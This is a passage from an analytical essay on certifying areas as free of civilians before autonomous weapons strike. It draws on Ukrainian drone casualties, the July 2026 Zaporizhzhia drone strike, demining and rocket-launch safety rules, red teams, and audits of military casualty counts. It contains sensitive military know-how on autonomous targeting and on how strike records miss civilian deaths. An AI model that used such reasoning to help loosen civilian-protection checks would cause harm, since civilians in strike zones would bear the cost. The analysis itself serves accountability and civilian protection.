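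UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026) reports that residents told the monitors that drones hunted them while they shopped for food, walked dogs, cycled or worked in the yard. A person cycling inside the belt may therefore be a soldier or a civilian.

These figures show that civilians live in the belt, but not how often commanders wrongly think it is empty. Operators steer most of these drones by live video and can often see whom they are attacking. Ukrinform's *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in frontline areas* reports that UN monitors concluded that Russian operators had attacked some civilians deliberately. In *Deadly drones* (2025), the monitors wrote that better targeting had made the weapons more precise but had "not increased civilian protection". Better targeting also helps operators who want to kill civilians. A fall in casualties does not prove that civilians have left,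 either. In October the monitors thought a local ceasefire around Oleshky might partly explain the lower toll in the Kherson region.

The counts are also least complete on the Russian-held side of the front, where Ukraine would open its cells and its commanders would need the counts most. Of the short-range drone casualties the monitors had recorded up to the spring of 2025, 89 per cent were on the Ukrainian-held side, partly because Russia attacked civilians there much more and partly because the monitors cannot enter occupied territory. In October 2026, they verified 12 civilian deaths from all weapons in occupied territory, while Russian authorities announced at least 90, most of which the monitors could not check. Civilians do remain there. ODIHR's *Civilian casualties rise sharply in Ukraine* (2026), from the human rights office of the security organisation OSCE, describes severe conditions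 for residents of Russian-occupied towns in the Kherson region.

The number of civilians in a place can also rise briefly. On 2 November 2026, bombs hit a school and its underground shelter in Komyshuvakha, in south-eastern Ukraine, where people had gathered to collect aid. Ukrainian authorities reported 72 deaths, and the monitors' *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026) confirms that dozens of the dead were civilians. Even an accurate count of the village's residents would not have shown how many people were in the school.

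### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone attack on the Zaporizhzhia petrol station on 6 July 2026 killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Early and later accounts differ on where the drone exploded. That day the head of the region, Ivan Fedorov, said it had hit the station's grounds and damaged cars there, according to Glavnoe. According to The Insider's summary of a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, the drone failed to fly around a building near the station and exploded nearby. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) adds that it hit a wall and scattered fragments over the area.

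The later account is probably more accurate, since it draws on people who examined the wreckage. Both accounts may also be true. The wall could have stood at the edge of the station's grounds, or another drone in the fatal one's group of about six could have hit the station.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why investigators think the drone chose its own target. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for receiving an operator's signals, and none of the group was transmitting. Their small Nvidia computers held pictures of the terrain and, according to Ukrainian experts, code for recognising particular kinds of target, such as propane tanks. The missing antennas show that nobody was steering the drones, but a drone following stored pictures to a fixed point wouldn't need an antenna either. The claim that the drone selected a target therefore depends mainly on the code, which only the Ukrainian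 side has described. The newspaper's photographs show the wreckage of two similar drones, not the one that killed the three people.

If the investigators are right, operators chose the petrol station and left the software to choose the tank. As in Carey's scheme, the humans decided on a place, but they had no reason to think it was empty. Customers come to a city petrol station all day, so an honest commander would have refused to certify it. The crash also shows that a certificate has to cover the ground below a weapon's approach, where people may be standing if the weapon fails. Ukraine says Russia has tested such drones since May over Zaporizhzhia, where people live. Ukraine is running its own tests over Crimea, which is also inhabited.

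### Where emptiness is easiest to establish

Certification is much easier to justify in places where few civilians ever go. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* (Deptula, 2023) argues that such weapons can reduce civilian harm, and several of the existing systems it lists work at sea, under water or in the air. The Phalanx gun has defended ships automatically for decades, the Spearfish torpedo has an automated mode, and the Iron Dome air-defence system can run without human input. Their record partly reflects their narrow target profiles, however, and not only where they operate. Phalanx, for example, looks for objects flying fast towards the ship, such as missiles, which carry no people.

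Deep water is probably the easiest place to certify as free of civilians. Almost no civilians go deeper than the keel of the largest ship, except in a few research and tourist submersibles, and a navy could ask the owners where those are. From 1979, the US Navy's CAPTOR mine waited in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected a submarine. It was meant to ignore surface ships. The main danger was to friendly submarines, which hide on purpose and seldom report where they are.

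Civilians are easier to rule out in high airspace than on the ground, because people have nowhere to hide there and airliners file flight plans and transmit their identity. A government can also close its airspace, and airlines generally obey, as they have over Ukraine since February 2022. But the closure has to cover the right airspace. In July 2014, Ukraine had closed the airspace over its eastern regions only up to 32,000 feet. Malaysia Airlines flight 17 was flying legally at 33,000 feet when a Russian-made missile shot it down, killing all 298 people aboard.

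Radar can detect ships on the open sea, and most large ships broadcast their position, but small fishing boats often don't. Civilians have also died in declared zones at sea. In February 1915, Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone, and in May one of its submarines sank the liner *Lusitania* there, killing more than 1,100 civilians. The German embassy had printed a warning in American newspapers, but the passengers sailed anyway. The submarine's captain recorded in his log that he had recognised a large passenger steamer, and his orders for the zone allowed him to sink her. His log is evidence against the claim in *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025) that the sinking shows submarines could not tell civilian targets from military ones.

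A remote location can also mislead commanders about whether the people there are civilians. In May 2004, American aircraft and troops attacked a camp at Mukaradeeb, in the Iraqi desert near Syria. Iraqi officials said the attack killed more than 40 people at a wedding, many of them women and children. American commanders said the camp was a way station for foreign fighters. General James Mattis, who commanded the Marines in the region, asked how many people would hold a wedding 80 miles from the nearest civilisation.

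Few civilians gather in the desert, but few fighters camp there either. Once a drone has spotted a gathering, the commander needs to know what share of desert gatherings are civilian, and she can't infer that from how empty the desert is. If there are as many herders' camps and weddings as fighters' camps, half of the gatherings will be civilian, however rare both are. So the desert's emptiness, which is good evidence that a cell picked at random has no civilians in it, is much weaker evidence when the commander picked the cell because somebody was there.

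Fortified lines are the last of the strong cases. The demilitarised zone between North and South Korea is four kilometres wide, and the fences, mines and guards along both edges have kept most people out for seventy years. But its southern half contains a village, Daeseong-dong, with well over a hundred residents. The army knows who they are and enforces a curfew, so it can exclude the village from any cell. It cannot know in advance about a defector crossing from the north, who approaches from the same direction as an attacker.

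The order below is a judgement from these cases.

| Place, from easiest to hardest to know as empty | What helps the commander | Who may be there anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Deep water below ships' keels | Almost no civilians go there | Friendly submarines |
| High airspace closed to civil flights | Airlines file plans and obey closures | An airliner just outside a badly drawn closure |
| A fenced and guarded strip | Guards control entry and know the residents | Defectors and people who lose their way |
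| Open sea away from shipping lanes | Radar finds large ships | Small boats without transmitters |
| Open desert | There are few hiding places | Herders, travellers and wedding guests |
| Farmland near a front | Most residents have left | Farmers, pensioners and rescuers |
| An evacuated town | Officials may know how many people left | People in cellars |
| An inhabited city | Very little | Almost anyone |

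A place ranks higher if it offers little cover, if somebody controls the ways in, and if civilians have few reasons to go there. A list of the people or vessels that might be present helps as much as a good camera, just as a roster helps with friendly troops. These conditions can change. Airspace ranks low in the table in peacetime because thousands of airliners use it. A fortified line drops several places if the cell is on the enemy's side, where the commander's guards cannot check who comes in.

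The target profile matters at sea as it does on land. A weapon that attacks people in boats can be used only where there are no fishermen, but if the weapon attacks only warships, the commander mainly needs to know about large civilian ships.

Carey's proposal is mainly for places low in the table. Navies and air-defence crews already use autonomous weapons in places near the top, where jamming and speed have been problems for decades. The new demand comes from the Ukrainian front, which is a mix of farmland, ruined villages and evacuated towns. A good record at sea would be weak evidence of how reliably a commander can certify a street in Kostiantynivka.

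### When the dead count as enemies

Staff who assume that a zone contains only enemies tend to record anyone killed there as an enemy. The records can then show no civilian deaths even if civilians were killed, and the next commander takes them as confirmation that no civilians go there.

Suppose a headquarters kills 100 people in cells it had certified as free of civilians, and 30 of them are civilians. If its staff classify everyone killed in those cells as an enemy, they will record 100 enemies and no civilians. An analyst who trusts those records can calculate, with 95 per cent confidence, that civilians make up less than 3 per cent of the people in such cells, when the true share is 30 per cent. The headquarters may then search less and allow strikes for longer periods. If it also trains recognition software on footage of the dead, all labelled "enemy", the software will learn to identify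 people who look like those 30 civilians as targets.

Between December 1968 and May 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemies in Vietnam's Mekong Delta during Operation Speedy Express, but it captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. The division explained that many guerrillas were unarmed or died at night in places where nobody could search for their weapons, which may account for part of the gap. An internal army inquiry later estimated that the operation had caused between 5,000 and 7,000 civilian casualties. Free-fire zones covered only part of the densely populated delta, so the pressure on units to report high body counts probably also contributed to these casualties.

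In 2012, the New York Times reported that the Obama administration in effect counted all men of military age in a drone strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence proved after their deaths that they were innocent. Such intelligence would rarely turn up, since few people investigate the death of someone already listed as an enemy. The footnote about military-age men in the 2013 policy may have been a response to that report.

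Israeli officers have described the same habit in Gaza. One told Haaretz in December 2024 that after the army announced it had killed more than 200 militants, checks confirmed only ten of the dead as known members of Hamas. Some of the other 190 or more may also have been fighters, because Israeli intelligence doesn't have every fighter's name, but the army had called them all militants before anyone checked. In November 2025, during a ceasefire, an Israeli strike near Khan Younis killed two young brothers whose family said they were collecting firewood. The army's statement described two suspects who had crossed the line marking its zone and posed a threat.

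The three hostages killed in Shejaiya were an exception. Soldiers examined their bodies because one of the men did not look Palestinian to them, and Israel soon knew all three names. If three unarmed Palestinians had died in the same street, the soldiers would have had less reason to look, and the army might have gone on believing that only enemies were there.

Staff can reduce this problem by recording why they classified each dead person as an enemy, and by writing "unknown" when they can't tell. The reason can be a uniform, a rifle or a name on a captured roster, but not the person's location, because the certificate already assumed that everyone there was an enemy. If 60 of 100 entries give only a location, the headquarters has evidence about 40 people and should exclude the other 60 when it estimates how many civilians its cells contain.

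## Checking a certificate before weapons are released

Honest records of who died can improve later certificates, but stopping a false one before anybody dies requires a second person who sees the evidence and can refuse. Carey's post for the Lieber Institute doesn't provide for such a person, so outside checking begins only if an attack goes wrong.

### What a checkable certificate contains

The reviewer needs enough detail to repeat the commander's reasoning and find its weak points. The table shows an invented certificate for cell 7, based on the probabilities calculated in earlier sections and the lower of the two walking densities.

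| Entry | Example for cell 7 | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary and margin | One square kilometre, with the weapon's programmed boundary 180 metres inside it | Compare the margin with the expected drift |
| Window | 14:00 to 14:10 | Check the times loaded into the weapon |
| Searches | Drone over the whole cell, 13:48 to 13:58, found nobody; former neighbours, reached by telephone, know of nobody who stayed | Replay the video and ring a neighbour |
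| Places not seen | Cellars, where about a third of families would be | Ask for evidence that doesn't depend on a camera |
| Starting chance and its source | 20 per cent, because ten of 50 similar cells turned out to be occupied last month | Check that the 50 cells were similar |
| Friendly units | All 40 answered by 13:55, none within two kilometres | Look for units missing from the list |
| Stated probability | 4 per cent that a civilian will be in the cell during the window | Repeat the calculation |
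| Dissent | One analyst thinks somebody lit a stove in the northern farmhouse | Speak to the analyst |
| Conditions that cancel it | Someone walks towards the cell, a unit goes silent, or the launch is late | Ask who is watching for these |

A headquarters that accepts one false clearance in a hundred would have to refuse this certificate, despite the staff's careful work, because the risk that civilians will be present is four percent. About three of those percentage points come from families the search may have missed, mostly in cellars, and the rest from people who may walk in. Another flight would barely reduce the risk, and although checking the farmhouse in person would help, it is on the enemy's side of the front.

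The starting chance is the easiest entry to abuse. If the commander writes 2 per cent instead of 20, the same searches give a final figure of about 1.3 per cent, and camera footage cannot show that the change is wrong. The reviewer therefore has to see where the number came from. The certificate should give any dissent in the analyst's own words, because a summary could leave it out, as happened with the reports of children in Uruzgan.

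### How deminers certify land

Deminers also have to conclude that something hidden is absent. The United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS) publishes international standards that national authorities adapt. UNMAS's *Land Release* (2009), as amended in 2019, describes three ways to release land that people suspect of containing mines or other explosives:

- In a non-technical survey, staff study records and interview residents and former fighters. If they find no evidence of explosives, the land is "cancelled", meaning that the authority drops the suspicion.
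- In a technical survey, teams enter the area with detectors, dogs or machines. Land where they find no evidence is "reduced".
- In clearance, teams remove or destroy all the specified explosives down to a set depth.

The authority must be equally confident that land is safe, whichever method it uses to release it. The test is "all reasonable effort". Teams that found nothing must show that their work could reasonably have been expected to find evidence of explosives if there had been any. A certificate that a kill box is free of civilians needs the same test. Demining teams must also record what they did and found, where and when, so that an investigator can reconstruct the decision if a mine turns up later.

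In demining, national authorities define in advance how much effort is enough, after consulting deminers and local people. UNMAS's *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* (2021) accepts that some risk always remains. Deminers may have incomplete information or may not have asked women, children or marginalised groups, who sometimes know of unreported explosives. A commander's staff could make the same mistake by telephoning only the village head.

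On a certificate, ground that nobody has seen has to count as possibly occupied, because the commander is asking for permission to attack there. This differs from mine clearance, where UNMAS says that inaccessible land should not count as suspect by default, because authorities would otherwise put large areas off limits without evidence.

### What inspection by sampling found

Some countries also inspect land cleared of mines before handing it over. Inspectors clear a sample again and reject the whole lot if they find too many faults. The method comes from factory quality control. The standard sets the limit at 0.35 per cent, or 35 faulty square metres in every 10,000 sampled. *A Review of External Post-Clearance Inspection in Mine Action* (2012), published by GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva, studied six countries that do this.

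In 2010, inspectors in five of the six countries cleared about 7.1 million square metres again, at an estimated cost of $5.9 million. GICHD counts about six mines found, but this includes two finds from the sixth country that it elsewhere says were not mines, so the true count was probably four or fewer. If the land had only just met the limit, inspectors would have found nearly 25,000 faulty square metres. GICHD concludes that the land was already much cleaner than the standard required and that sampling added little confidence. *Hazards and quality control in humanitarian demining* also finds that the sampling plans are not always the best choice once their cost is considered.

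Results from one country, which GICHD does not name, are less reassuring. Inspectors sampled only 1 per cent of the cleared land and found two serious faults in 2010. If both were mines and the sample was typical, the rest held about 200 more. The true number may have been lower, because inspectors chose places partly for their likelihood of containing mines. But unofficial reports said people had found 83 missed explosives in land already handed over.

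Sampling is also unlikely to find a single mine. In GICHD's worked example, inspectors check 339 square metres of a 1,350-square-metre lot, so they have a 25 per cent chance of finding the one mine in it. A reviewer who rechecked a quarter of cell 7 would have at most the same chance of finding one hidden family.

Inspection still seems to affect how people work. Officials and clearance organisations told GICHD that deminers are more careful when they expect a check, and this was the main reason all six countries wanted to keep inspections. For improvised bombs, where inspectors struggle to define or recognise a fault in the finished work, GICHD's *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide* recommends concentrating on the people, equipment and procedures. Checks on certificates will often need the same approach, because inspectors can't take their time over a cell on enemy ground.

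### How launch crews clear the sea and sky

Rocket launches are closer to a kill box in one respect, because people can enter the danger area after a search. American rules, in the eCFR's *Safety criteria*, allow a commercial launch only if the expected number of casualties among the public is no more than 1 in 10,000. This limit excludes people in aircraft and workers at neighbouring launch sites, who have separate limits. An earlier rule, reproduced by LegalFix, set the same overall limit but also excluded people on ships. The current rules also limit each member of the public's chance of becoming a casualty from a launch to one in a million.

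The launch company calculates where debris could fall and draws hazard areas on land, at sea and in the air. It publishes warnings for sailors and pilots, blocks roads where necessary, and searches the hazard areas on launch day. Before ignition, the crew must confirm a list of conditions, including the results of the search. The company must name in advance who can order a hold and give them direct access to live safety information. It must also record the safety channels during the countdown.

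The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses the launches, ties the quality of the search to the danger. FAA's *Control of Hazard Areas* (2022) gives the example of a place where anyone present would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a casualty. That is 100 times the individual limit, so the search should have less than a 1 in 100 chance of missing a person there. In symbols, if *r* is the risk to someone who is present and *m* is the chance that the search misses them, then

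*r* × *m* ≤ 1/1,000,000

In an earlier example, an autonomous weapon came across half of the people who entered a cell and wrongly attacked one in five of those, so *r* was 0.1. Under the FAA's rule, the search could miss no more than one person in 100,000. The ten-minute drone search misses about one in six even if nobody is in a cellar.

The overall limit gives a similar result. That weapon is expected to attack about one civilian for every 20 one-hour windows, which is roughly 500 times the FAA's limit. The expected toll for the version that targets only tanks is two and a half times the limit, but that doesn't count people hurt by blast. The FAA's limits are for peacetime, and the law of war permits greater risks.

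Crews do stop launches. In October 2014, one called off the launch of an Antares rocket off Virginia because a sailboat had entered the restricted area. The Christian Science Monitor's *Antares launch scrubbed due to boat in restricted zone* puts the boat 40 to 50 miles offshore, in a restricted area of 1,400 square miles. According to Air & Space's *What Was the Deal With That Boat Scuttling Last Night’s Rocket Launch?*, seven or eight patrol boats had begun clearing the area four hours before the scheduled launch, and three aircraft joined them an hour later. They spotted the sailboat early, but no one aboard answered the radio or responded when a plane circled and dipped a wing. At about four knots, the boat could not leave in time. The rocket exploded during launch the following evening.

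In 2022, a cruise ship stopped a SpaceX launch about 30 seconds before lift-off, The Hill reports. On 25 March 2026, a fishing boat delayed a launch from Norway by about ten minutes. *Isar Aerospace canceled the launch of the Spectrum rocket*, from Ukraine's Space Center, reports that the countdown then ran past the end of the launch window and the automatic system cancelled the attempt just before ignition.

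### What a commander can copy

Both practices depend on conditions that a commander may lack. Mines seldom move, so deminers can take weeks and their conclusion can remain true for years. Deminers can also walk the ground and ask residents, who usually want them to succeed, whereas civilians who hear a drone may hide from it. Launch crews can publish the place and time of the danger, but a commander who did this for cell 7 would also tell the enemy when to leave.

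The FAA also tells launch companies to allow for movement after the search ends by searching a buffer as wide as the distance a ship could travel in that time. For the original cell 7, last observed at 13:00 with a window closing at 15:00, a person on foot could come from eight kilometres away, so the commander would have to search about 234 square kilometres to clear one square kilometre. If the search ends at 13:58 and the window closes at 14:10, the search area needed to account for people on foot falls to about six square kilometres. But a car at 40 kilometres an hour can cover eight kilometres in those 12 minutes, so the commander would still have to search about 234 square kilometres unless somebody blocks the roads.

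A strike can be stopped before the weapon leaves the ground, but waiting may have serious consequences. A rocket company that holds a launch may lose a day or an expensive launch window, while a commander who holds a strike may let an enemy battery move or leave soldiers under fire. Demining officials can face the opposite pressure. GICHD's *Integrating Liability into Mine Action Frameworks* says that fear of being held liable for later accidents can make people hesitate to release land. Commanders under pressure to attack therefore have a greater need than demining officials for a reviewer whose career doesn't depend on the attack going ahead.

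Rocket launches and drone strikes differ more after take-off. If a malfunctioning rocket could cause enough casualties, American rules require a system that can end its flight, with a design reliability of 99.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A jammed drone may have only its clock to end its flight. The launch rules that carry over best are those that need no access to the cell: a named person who can order a hold, recorded communications, and a search requirement that increases with the danger.

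### Reviewers, red teams and exercises

Armed forces already send some strikes to a higher authority for approval. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the defence secretary approved every high-casualty strike that commanders had to send him. The requirement may have discouraged weak proposals, but a record with no refusals is little evidence that he checked the strikes he approved.

American launch rules define the reviewer's role more clearly. A safety official may examine every part of the operation and has direct access to the mission director. The director gives final approval but must ensure that all the official's concerns are addressed. An army could go further and let the reviewer block a certificate. The reviewer should also be able to order new evidence, since watching the same video again would not reveal a family in the cellar.

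The search results become outdated during the review. At the higher walking density, there is a 16 per cent chance that somebody will walk into an empty cell during a 20-minute review. The reviewer should therefore read the file while the drone is still searching and make the final decision after one last look.

A red team tries to prove its own side wrong. After the Kabul strike of August 2021, Lieutenant General Said recommended using one to counter confirmation bias in strike teams. The Pentagon's 2022 plan on civilian harm also called for red teams in targeting. Commands later stopped work on the plan, and the military seems to have published no results. A red team could earn a bonus for each person it is confirmed to have found in a cell that staff are about to certify. It should not be paid for each cell it blocks, because that would give it a reason to block them all.

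Planted tests have a better record of exposing failure. In 2015, American government testers carried fake bombs and weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News. Airports also insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures to see whether screeners notice them. Search-and-rescue researchers hide dummies and volunteers outdoors to measure how many people searchers find. American military training centres employ actors as villagers, but no army seems to have published how often its staff would have certified these mock villages as empty.

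Such a test would take few resources. Each week, a headquarters could slip a few recordings of villages with hidden volunteers into the queue of proposed cells. If staff cleared three out of ten of these recordings, the reviewer would have a reason to distrust that week's real certificates. The staff might also search more carefully, as deminers reportedly do when they expect an inspection.

Legal advisers are the most widely used safeguard. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to have them available to commanders. An adviser can notice that nobody has checked an informant's claim, but can also follow the law correctly and still approve a false certificate, because the law requires reasonable checks rather than a correct result. Published figures on how many mistaken strikes advisers have prevented are hard to find.

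A minimum search time is the simplest rule to enforce, and one would have ruled out the 11-second scans in Iraq and Syria. The FAA's formula can set the minimum. Suppose an army accepts a one-in-1,000 chance that the weapon attacks any given civilian in the cell, a limit 1,000 times looser than the FAA's. If *r* is 0.1, the search can miss at most one person in 100, and the drone in the earlier example would need about 26 minutes by the search formula. It would need 64 minutes to meet the FAA's limit. If a third of families are in cellars, the drone can't meet either limit however long it flies, and the commander must find other evidence or refuse to sign.

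### Why approving the weapon doesn't approve the cell

States also review weapons before their forces may use them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the protocol's parties to determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. A 2012 Pentagon directive added a process in which senior officials approve or reject new uses of autonomy. Work, a former deputy defence secretary, stresses in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that the directive didn't require a human to supervise every step of an attack.

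Such caution has stopped at least one weapon, LOCAAS, a small flying munition the United States developed after the Gulf War to find hidden missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search a kill box of 62 square miles (160 square kilometres) and destroy whatever matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but according to Work, the Pentagon never fielded it, because leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially in larger or longer searches. A data link could have helped, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack.

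Those leaders could judge how risk generally grows with area, but they could not know who would be in a particular box on a particular afternoon. The expected number of civilians attacked is *n* × *q*, where *n* is the average number of civilians the weapon comes across and *q* is the chance that it attacks each one. Tests of the weapon estimate only *q*. Suppose *q* is one in 1,000. In a cell where the weapon comes across 0.1 civilians on average, the expected number attacked is 1 in 10,000, the same as the FAA's limit for a launch. On a village street where it comes across 100, the expected number is 0.1, although the weapon has passed the same review.

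The test result may not hold everywhere either. A weapon that rarely mistakes civilians for soldiers on an American desert range may do so more often among farmers carrying hoes, or in snow. CNA expects that traditional tests will not suit systems whose behaviour can change as they adapt after testing. The approval should therefore list the software version and the terrain, weather and kinds of people in the tests, so that the certificate's reviewer can refuse a cell where these differ.

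## Auditing certificates after strikes

A reviewer who accepts the certificate for cell 7 may never learn whether it was true. If the strike kills nobody, or if staff record the dead as enemies, nobody at headquarters has a reason to check. An auditor would check anyway, but would need evidence from a source other than the sensors and people behind the certificate. Such evidence is hard to get because the cell is usually on the enemy's side of the front, the strike may have destroyed the house and killed everyone in it, and the only pictures may come from the drone that originally searched the cell.

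A second flight by the same drone is a poor audit. In the thousand invented cells from earlier sections, with a third of families in cellars, the commander certified 889 cells after a ten-minute search, and 89 of them held a family. Another ten-minute flight over all 889 would find only about 18 of those families, because most of them were in cellars both times. The auditor would report that 2 per cent of the certificates were false, when the true figure was 10 per cent.

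The strike site may not survive for auditors to examine. In March 2019, American aircraft bombed a crowd near Baghuz, in eastern Syria. An early military assessment put the dead at about 70, most of them women and children, and an Air Force lawyer reported a possible war crime. The New York Times later found that no investigation had followed and that coalition forces had bulldozed the site. A Pentagon review in 2022 accepted only four civilian deaths and classified the other dead as fighters. Because the site was bulldozed, outsiders have little evidence there to check either account against.

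### A careful signer and an empty cell

Whether the commander acted reasonably and whether the cell was empty are separate questions. An investigator can often answer the first from the headquarters' files, because the law judges commanders on the information available to them. The files can't show whether the cell was empty, since even the certificate that missed the elderly couple in the cellar would have had an excellent file. Carey's first question for investigators, in the Lieber Institute post, is whether the cell was correctly classified, which could mean either that the commander classified it reasonably or that it was in fact empty.

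To learn who was at the site of a strike, investigators have to interview survivors and neighbours, check hospital and burial records, or inspect the site. The American military has seldom done so. The Center for Civilians in Conflict's *In Search of Answers* examined 228 US military investigations into alleged civilian casualties in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Investigators had inspected the site in only 16 per cent of these cases, according to The Intercept (2020). Assessors interviewed survivors or witnesses in two of the 1,311 cases in Khan's collection, reprinted in part by the Pulitzer Prizes.

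An advancing army can visit the cells it has captured, but these may differ from the cells it never reached. A visit weeks later can establish who died and who used to live there, but probably not who passed through unharmed.

### Calibration and the rule of three

With enough ground truth, an auditor can check whether a headquarters is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. If it is, about 99 in 100 of the cells it certified at 99 per cent should have been free of civilians. The table gives invented results for one headquarters.

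| Stated chance that the cell is empty | Cells audited | False certificates expected | False certificates found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 3 | 12 |
| 96% | 100 | 4 | 5 |
| 90% | 50 | 5 | 5 |

This headquarters' confidence estimates are about right when it expresses some doubt, but when it says it is 99 per cent confident, it is wrong four times as often as that figure implies. Until its estimates improve, reviewers should treat "99 per cent" as 96 per cent.

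Besides checking calibration, the auditor has to check that cells with high ratings are empty more often than cells with low ones. If a fifth of the cells in a district are occupied, staff who write "80 per cent" on every form are perfectly calibrated, but their ratings don't help the commander tell occupied cells from empty ones. To compare high and low ratings, the auditor has to include cells the commander refused to certify. Cells she certified but never attacked are also useful, because no explosion has disturbed the evidence or driven the residents away.

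Suppose the auditor finds no false certificates at all. If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no failures in *n* audits is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the results leave plausible, by the usual 95 per cent convention, is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

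*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, the headquarters can claim a failure rate below 1 per cent after 300 clean audits, but only below 10 per cent after 30.

The rule assumes that audits detect every false clearance. If they detect only a share *s*, the limit becomes 3/(*ns*). For example, if audits detect half of false clearances, the same 300 clean results support only a rate below 2 per cent.

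| Clean audits | Audits notice every false clearance | They notice half | They notice a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 15% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.5% |

The last column is roughly what the second drone flight achieved. Counting only strikes that hurt civilians may be an even weaker check. If a false clearance leads to a known casualty one time in ten, then 300 strikes without a known casualty are consistent with up to 10 per cent of certificates being false.

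Shared causes of error weaken the result further. If the 300 certificates come from 30 days, and bad weather or a lying informant tends to spoil a whole day's certificates, the auditor has closer to 30 independent cases than 300. The limit could then be nearer 10 per cent than 1.

An army can estimate *s* by giving its auditors planted cases too and counting how many they catch. It can also compare two kinds of audit. Suppose a drone team finds 20 false clearances among a set of certificates and an interview team finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The drone team found 12 of the interview team's 30, or 40 per cent. If it found the same share of all false clearances, there were 20/0.4 = 50 in total. The two teams found 38 between them, so they missed 12. Researchers estimate war deaths from overlapping lists in the same way. The estimate will be too low if the same people tend to be missing from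 both lists, as when a family dies together in a cellar and has no neighbours to report the deaths.

### Why complaints are not enough

Most inquiries start with a complaint or a news report. These can lead investigators to the worst cases, but they can't be used to calculate how often certificates are false. Suppose 40 of 1,000 certificates are false, civilians are harmed in ten of the cells those 40 cover, and headquarters receives complaints about four of the ten. An officer who divides four by 1,000 gets a failure rate of 0.4 per cent, a tenth of the real one. A random sample of 300 certificates would include about 12 false ones, or 4 per cent.

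A command could also truthfully record very few complaints because it has no way to receive them. After the American attack on Venezuela in January 2026, the British monitoring group Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to the responsible command and learned that the command had no way to receive it, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

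Somebody outside the headquarters should draw the sample, and only after the windows have closed, because staff who knew in advance which certificates an auditor would check could take more care over those. The sample should also include strikes that seemed to go well. Holder similarly asks states to publish transcripts, cockpit audio and video from uneventful uses of force, because they would show how crews normally reach a decision.

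Khan and another journalist, Anand Gopal, have probably come closest to such an audit. In Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), they describe going house to house through bombed areas of northern Iraq. They used satellite images to find destroyed buildings they might have missed, and left out houses that people had demolished in revenge after the Islamic State was driven out. Because they looked for damage instead of complaints, the 103 air strikes they documented included those that hurt no civilians. One in five of the 103 had killed civilians, 75 people in all, and the coalition had acknowledged none of those deaths.

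Democracy Now! (2017) reports that the coalition counted 89 strikes that killed civilians among its more than 14,000 in Iraq, or about one in 157. If the 103 strikes had been a random sample, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share of strikes that killed civilians would run from about 13 to 28 per cent. The low end is about 20 times the coalition's figure.

The sample was not random, because the reporters could work only in places Iraqi forces had retaken. Gopal thinks this made the result too low, since the coalition had unusually good informants there. Some of the strikes may have been Iraqi, but the rate was about the same for those the reporters could attribute to the coalition. One town, Shura, was terribly damaged but probably had the fewest civilian deaths, because most residents had left before the bombing. This suggests that evacuation can protect people, though confirming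 that it had done so in Shura took a visit.

### Military and independent counts

The same gap appears across the whole campaign against the Islamic State. Airwars' *US-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria* sets the two totals side by side:

| | Civilian deaths | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition | 1,437 | 342 |
| Airwars | 8,220–13,294 | 1,538 |

Airwars counts six to nine times as many deaths as the coalition does, mostly because it includes incidents that the coalition doesn't accept. It lists 4.5 times as many incidents, but its average toll per incident is only 1.3 to 2 times as high.

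Khan's files help explain why the military accepted so few reports. Assessors often rejected a report because they had no record of a strike at that time and place, or because the video showed no bodies in the rubble, although the footage was often too short to tell. In many cases, the command that approved the strike also examined it. In more than half of the cases the military accepted, one or two civilians had entered the target area after the weapon was on its way and were killed. That share may partly reflect which deaths the assessors could see on video.

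Airwars can be wrong too. It works mostly from local reports, and it includes an incident that the coalition has not confirmed only if there are two or more credible sources and coalition action nearby was likely. Local sources may describe a fighter as a civilian or blame an aircraft for an artillery shell. Airwars also leaves out deaths that nobody reported, and separately lists between 7,870 and 12,564 deaths for which responsibility is disputed. But the New York Times visited strike sites, including some where the military had rejected the reports, and found hundreds of uncounted deaths, so Airwars' errors are unlikely to explain most of the gap between the two counts.

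Outsiders can check a count more easily when they know which places it covers. Al Jazeera's *US military releases data on civilian harm in war on ISIL* reports that the American military gave Airwars coordinates for 341 of the incidents it had acknowledged. Those coordinates help researchers match acknowledged incidents with local reports, but researchers would need the coordinates of every strike to find incidents missing from the count.

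Britain says it killed one civilian in eight years of bombing the Islamic State. Airwars' *The hidden casualties of Britain's war* (2023) identifies eight probable British strikes in which the coalition accepts that at least 32 civilians died. According to Airwars, the coalition accepted a death if it was more likely than not to have occurred, while Britain is believed to use something like the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

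The more-likely-than-not test also distorts a count of false certificates. Suppose an auditor examines ten certificates and judges each 40 per cent likely to have been false. Under this test, the auditor would record no failures, although the best estimate is four. The auditor should leave verdicts to the courts and assess calibration by recording the probabilities and adding them up.

### How journalists reversed the account of the Kabul strike

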